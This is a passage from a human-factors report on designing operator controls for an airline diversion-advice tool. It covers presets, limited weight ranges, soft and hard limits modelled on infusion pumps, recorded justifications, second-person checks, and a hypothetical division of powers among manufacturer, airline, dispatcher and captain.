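Plays halved the time an attack took in the city, but the difference in overall score between plays and manual control could easily be due to chance. People also answered fewer messages when they used plays, perhaps because they concentrated too much on the cameras. The camera tools lowered the overall score, although participants rated them just as useful as the plays, at 6.75 out of 7. Fern and colleagues suggest that each play matched a task directly, whereas people had to work out when a camera tool would help. People may also have to work out when adjusting a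 weight slider would help.

In a study by Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa, twenty pilots tried a playbook interface for working with an automated co-pilot in a flight simulator, and they preferred it. *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2023) reports that the pilots were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible and supervise, but would still rather have flown with a human co-pilot. These opinions don't show whether the interface led to better decisions.

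### Who selects the preset

Software can also select a preset itself, as DLR plans for its tablet application to do after a technical failure. Researchers call automation "adaptive" if the system decides how much it does and "adaptable" if the user decides. In a 2022 review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, Gloria Calhoun argues for letting the user decide.

The evidence on performance is less decisive. Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) had 36 people run a simulated process control system for four hours, partly in loud noise. Some chose the level of automation themselves, while for others the system changed it in response to events or to their performance. Performance was not clearly better under any method. The people who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

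For a diversion tool, a reasonable compromise is for the software to suggest a preset and the crew to confirm it. A sensor can detect an engine failure faster than a pilot can find the right menu, but it can't detect that a passenger has fallen ill.

### When no preset fits

If a passenger has a heart attack on an aircraft whose rudder has jammed, a medical preset favours a nearby hospital, while a technical preset favours a long runway with little crosswind. Neither preset was designed to handle both problems. Fern and colleagues warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit work in which tasks change often, and that people then need an easy way to modify them.

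Shaw, Emfield and colleagues (2010) tested this objection with people controlling three simulated drones. When an unexpected event occurred that the plays handled badly, participants had to take manual control. Those who had both the most powerful plays and the option of manual control reacted fastest. Using plays evidently did not make them slow to abandon one, at least in a short experiment.

This evidence supports using presets if operators can adjust a weight or override the recommendation. It is weaker evidence about presets that fit slightly badly, because operators may never notice the problem.

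### How many combinations someone has to test

Five controls with five positions each give 3,125 combinations, compared with 13 presets in the ACFP. A computer can rank airports under all of them quickly, but experts still have to judge whether the rankings make sense. If they check each preset or combination on 20 emergencies and need ten minutes per ranking, the 13 presets would take about 43 hours and the 3,125 combinations about 10,400 hours.

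| What the operator may do | Groups of settings | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Select one of 13 presets | 13 | 43 hours |
| Select a preset, then move one of two weights a step up or down | 65 | 217 hours |
| Set five controls with three positions each | 243 | 810 hours |
| Set five controls with five positions each | 3,125 | 10,417 hours |

Testing every combination would take one expert nearly six years of full-time work, and adding a sixth control would multiply that by five. If the operator can make only one small change to a preset, testing takes between five and six weeks. This limit also keeps the operator close to settings that experts have already approved.

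A tester can't check every position of a smooth slider, but if scores are weighted sums, checking the ends of its range is enough to compare two airports. The gap between their scores changes in a straight line as the weights change, so if airport B beats airport C at both ends, it also beats C everywhere in between. With five sliders, a tester can check the 32 combinations in which each slider is at one end of its range. The tester has to compare airports in pairs, because looking only at the winners can miss a problem. In the worked example, B won at one end of the time slider and A at the other, but C won in the middle.

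Limited ranges make this check useful. If the sliders can move anywhere, almost any airport will rank first at some setting, and the test will show only that the settings affect the result. With a narrow range, the maker may be able to show that a poor airport doesn't rank first in any test case. The shortcut does not work for a language model, because its response to a change of wording follows no such formula.

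European researchers have tried to reduce the problem by having pilots express their goals at a higher level. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for rerouting and diversions that works from the pilot's "operational intentions". The team, which included people from the manufacturers Embraer and Thales, was analysing how the pilot and assistant together could create a hazard, and hoped to use the analysis for certification too. This should be easier with a short list of intentions than with thousands of slider positions, though the project was still exploring how to divide the roles.

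### Limited ranges

A range limits the damage from a mistaken or biased change, much as the cap did in the delegation example. It also lets the designer decide which factors an operator can trade against each other. In the airport example, C came first because raising the weight on time reduced the weight on landing safety. If safety stays at 0.20 and the extra weight comes only from medical care, B leads until the weight on time reaches about 0.51, then A leads, and C never comes first. The operator can still choose between a faster arrival and a better hospital but can't accidentally reduce the weight on landing safety.

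Limiting the slider's range may exclude the best setting for an unusual flight. A very narrow range also gives operators little real control.

### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

Hospitals have for years used two kinds of limit on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. A "smart" pump stores dose limits for each drug in its library. If a nurse enters a dose above the soft limit, the pump gives a warning, which the nurse can override. If the dose is above the hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse lowers the dose.

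Suppose a pump has a soft limit of 10 units an hour for a drug and a hard limit of 20. A nurse who intends to give 12 can confirm the rate and continue, but one who types 120 by mistake has to correct it. If the nurse means to enter 1 and types 9, the pump gives no warning.

In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) examined more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit. The hard limits blocked 160 attempts to exceed them, some for many times the maximum dose. Staff overrode 79% of the warnings at the soft upper limits, but they changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such a warning, about 13 times as many as the hard limits blocked.

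A high override rate therefore doesn't mean a soft limit is useless. The overrides may also have been correct, since a very sick baby may need an unusually high dose. But 17% of infusions produced most of the alerts, so some staff may stop reading them.

Hard limits, which stop people, give much more protection than soft limits, which show a warning that people can dismiss. Trbovich, Pinkney and colleagues (2010) tested both by having 24 nurses give drugs in a simulated ward. When the prescribed dose was above the hard limit, 75% of nurses corrected it with a smart pump, compared with 38% with an ordinary one. When the dose was above only the soft limit, the smart pump made no significant difference.

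Results from real wards were less encouraging. Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2005) studied 744 admissions for heart surgery, with the pumps' warnings switched on in some periods and off in others. The warnings did not measurably reduce serious medication errors, and the researchers recorded 25 cases of preventable harm across all the periods. Nurses bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of infusions, so its limits could not protect those patients. The researchers thought this partly explained the result.

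Even perfect use of the library would not have prevented most of the harm. Nuckols, Bower and colleagues (2008) reviewed the records of 4,604 intensive care patients and found 100 preventable injuries from intravenous drugs. Only four involved an error that the smart pumps were designed to catch. Many of the others happened because staff did not monitor the patient or act when a problem appeared.

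A diversion tool could use both kinds of limit. A soft limit would warn a pilot who raised the weight on time unusually far, and a hard limit would stop the pilot from raising it past a fixed maximum. Neither would detect a moderate change made for a bad reason, or an outdated runway report.

### Safety constraints that stay fixed

A landing safety constraint works like a hard limit, but it restricts the airports instead of the weights. Operators should not be able to relax it from the settings screen, because they might do so to solve another problem and forget what it protects.

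Miller describes a related idea, a "backplane" of rules and priorities that the software applies to every instruction. People share many such rules without stating them, so a football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot its opponents, but someone has to write them down for software. For example, if a play would reduce a drone's fuel to the minimum, the software should warn the person before carrying it out.

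A fixed constraint can be wrong in an emergency. With a fire on board, a short runway five minutes away may be safer than a long one thirty minutes away. A diversion tool can handle this by showing the lowest-risk options and the limit each one breaks, as DLR's application does when no airport qualifies. The pilot can also fly to an airport that the tool excludes, because the constraint restricts only what the software recommends, whereas an infusion pump's hard limit restricts the dose itself.

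### Keeping the default in view

When an operator changes a weight, the tool can show the default recommendation beside the adjusted one. This helps the operator notice unexpected effects, such as the move from B to C. It would also make manipulation easier to spot, because a dispatcher who tuned the ranking to favour the home base would leave a record that the default favoured another airport.

The comparison should use real units, such as "eight minutes sooner, but no trauma centre". *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* proposes a similar "scratch pad", where the operator enters a plan and the software estimates its risk, fuel use and arrival time. Battiste and colleagues describe the ACFP's sliders as a way to explore "what if" questions, and a comparison would make the answers easier to read.

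None of these studies tested the side-by-side display by itself, so the evidence for it is indirect. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) studied people who used automated advice to control uncrewed vehicles. More information about the system generally helps people use it accurately, but participants who could choose how much to see were no more accurate than those with a fixed display. That is a reason to keep the comparison on the screen instead of having the operator open it.

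Always showing the default takes up screen space and could make operators cling to it. In a study by Layton and colleagues, pilots tested alternatives more strictly than the computer's first suggestion, and a constantly visible default might have a similar effect.

### Automatic return to default

Resetting to the default after each flight keeps a setting meant for one flight from affecting the next. The terrain warnings that stayed muted in Alaska show why the reset should not depend on the operator remembering it. The ACFP already loads tested weights for each new emergency when the operator selects a play.

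It is better to reset the weights when a diversion ends than on a timer, which could change them while a pilot is comparing airports and reverse the ranking for no visible reason. The main drawback of a reset is that an operator with a good reason to use the same settings twice has to enter them again.

Operators can safely carry some preferences from one aircraft to another. Shively and colleagues suggest a profile that would store how an operator prefers to communicate with the automation. Such a profile could include text size or the level of detail in explanations, but it should not include the weight given to landing safety.

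### A reason that someone will read

Asking operators for a reason discourages changes they would find hard to defend, and the airline can learn from their answers. The best evidence comes from medicine. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with 248 clinicians in 47 practices to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for infections that antibiotics do not treat. Some clinicians had to type a justification for these prescriptions, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they left it blank, a note that they had given none appeared instead.

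Over 18 months, unnecessary prescriptions fell from 23% to 5% of visits in practices that required a justification, and from 24% to 13% in the comparison group. The requirement therefore accounted for a drop of about 7 percentage points, and doctors could still prescribe whatever they wanted. The result supports asking for a reason that colleagues can see, but these doctors were not making life-or-death decisions in an emergency.

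In an emergency, the software should save every query automatically and ask for the reason after landing. During the flight, the operator could record a fact such as "patient not breathing" with one tap, and the software would save the time. A reason written later may be more flattering than the real one, and this record would help check it.

Reviewers should also read a sample of cases where crews kept the default settings. If the airline questions crews only when they change a setting, crews may accept a bad ranking to avoid the paperwork.

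### A second person's approval

A second person can catch a mistake or challenge a change made for convenience. Airline crews already use a routine for this that Shively and colleagues describe as "verbalize, verify, monitor". One pilot states an intended action, the other confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. A captain might say, "I'm putting more weight on time because the patient has stopped breathing", before moving the slider.

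Double checks work less well if the second person follows the first. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 received an independent one. In most of the rest, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second nurse's check. Required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, and each check added about 6.4 minutes.

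The colleague should therefore hear the reason before seeing the new ranking, and decide whether that reason justifies giving time more weight. Even that won't help if both pilots want to reach the same home base. The check also takes time and may be impossible with one pilot on board, so it makes most sense for changes beyond a soft limit. An airline can require approval for those changes and still let a captain override the recommendation without asking permission.

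### Before departure or during the emergency

Settings chosen before departure can go through the same kind of review as other airline procedures. Shively and colleagues explain that expert teams develop these procedures, which then pass through internal and regulatory checks. Someone who changes the settings during an emergency can use the latest information, but may be tired, frightened or busy flying the aircraft.

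*An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* draws a similar distinction between planned changes in automation and changes made in response to events. It gives the example of CHIMP, a robot in a US government competition. The tasks were known in advance, so its team could practise each one and find the best level of automation for it. An airline can also practise a medical diversion, but it cannot know which passenger will fall ill or what the weather will be.

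Shively and colleagues also propose "working agreements", which combine advance planning with current information. The agreements specify who does what under which conditions, and the crew can put them into effect quickly. For example, the software may follow a route by itself but must ask the operator if it detects a hazard.

Such an agreement could set the weights for different situations in advance. Doctors, pilots and dispatchers might agree that time should have a weight of 0.35 for a stable patient and 0.55 for one who has stopped breathing. During the flight, the captain would report the patient's condition and the software would apply the agreed weight, so the captain would not have to decide under pressure how much extra flying time a better hospital is worth.

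In the briefing before departure, the crew could discuss exceptions, such as an airport with no ground staff that night. They might also know more about the hospitals near an airport than the software's data includes. Still, no list of conditions will be complete, so the captain needs some freedom to adjust the weights in flight.

### An illustration for the diversion adviser

The table below illustrates one way to divide these powers. The design is hypothetical and untested, and an airline would need to run simulator trials before using it.

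| Who | May change | When | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The formula, fixed safety constraints and the outer range of each weight | Before approval and in tested updates | Version number and test results |
| Airline | Presets within the manufacturer's ranges, soft limits and stricter safety constraints | Between flights, after review by pilots, dispatchers and medical advisers | Dated notice to crews with the reason and the approver's name |
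| Dispatcher | Notes about airports for one flight; weights on time and medical care in a trial ranking sent to the captain | Before departure and during the flight | All queries, with a short reason for each proposal |
| Captain | The preset, the patient's condition, and the weights on time and medical care within the range | During the flight, until the diversion ends | All queries and the default ranking, with a reason after landing |
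| Captain, by override | The destination, including an airport the tool excludes | At any time | The recommendation, the chosen airport and a reason after landing |

Nobody can change the weight on landing safety during a flight. The airline can tighten the manufacturer's safety constraints but can't loosen them. Crews can see the weights in every preset, so they would notice if managers reduced the weight on medical care to save money.

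Suppose the captain in the worked example selects the medical preset. The tool excludes C because of its runway and recommends B. A few minutes later, the cabin crew report that the patient has stopped breathing. The captain enters this on the tablet, and the software proposes raising the weight on time from 0.35 to 0.55 and lowering the weight on medical care by the same amount.

The new weight is above the airline's soft limit of 0.50, so the captain reads the reason aloud and the first officer agrees. The tool now ranks A first and shows B beside it as the default. Because A has only a small clinic, the captain asks the dispatcher whether paramedics can meet the aircraft there. If they can't, the captain can still choose B without changing the weights back.
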